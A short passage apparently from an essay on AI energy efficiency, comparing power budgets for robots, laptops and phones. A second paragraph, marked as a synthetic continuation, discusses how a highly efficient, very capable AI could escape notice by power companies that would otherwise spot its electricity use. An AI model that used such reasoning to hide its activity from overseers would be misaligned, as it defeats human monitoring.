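Efficiency matters most for machines that carry their own power. Cannell thinks poor energy efficiency is partly why robots have lagged behind other AI. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 1 kW computer for two hours if it never moved, or a 100 W computer for 20 hours. A laptop with a 70-watt-hour battery could run a 100 W system for 42 minutes. A phone would need a system that draws only a few watts, since it would overheat at 100 W.

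Highly efficient AI would also be harder to detect. Another commenter on Cannell's essay suggested that energy companies would notice a jump in electricity use if someone built an AI much more capable than people. Kokotajlo thought this plausible, since nobody can hide a supercomputer from its power supplier. Running 10,000 human-level systems at 20 kW each would draw 200 megawatts, enough to stand out on most local grids, while running them at 100 W each would draw one megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes.
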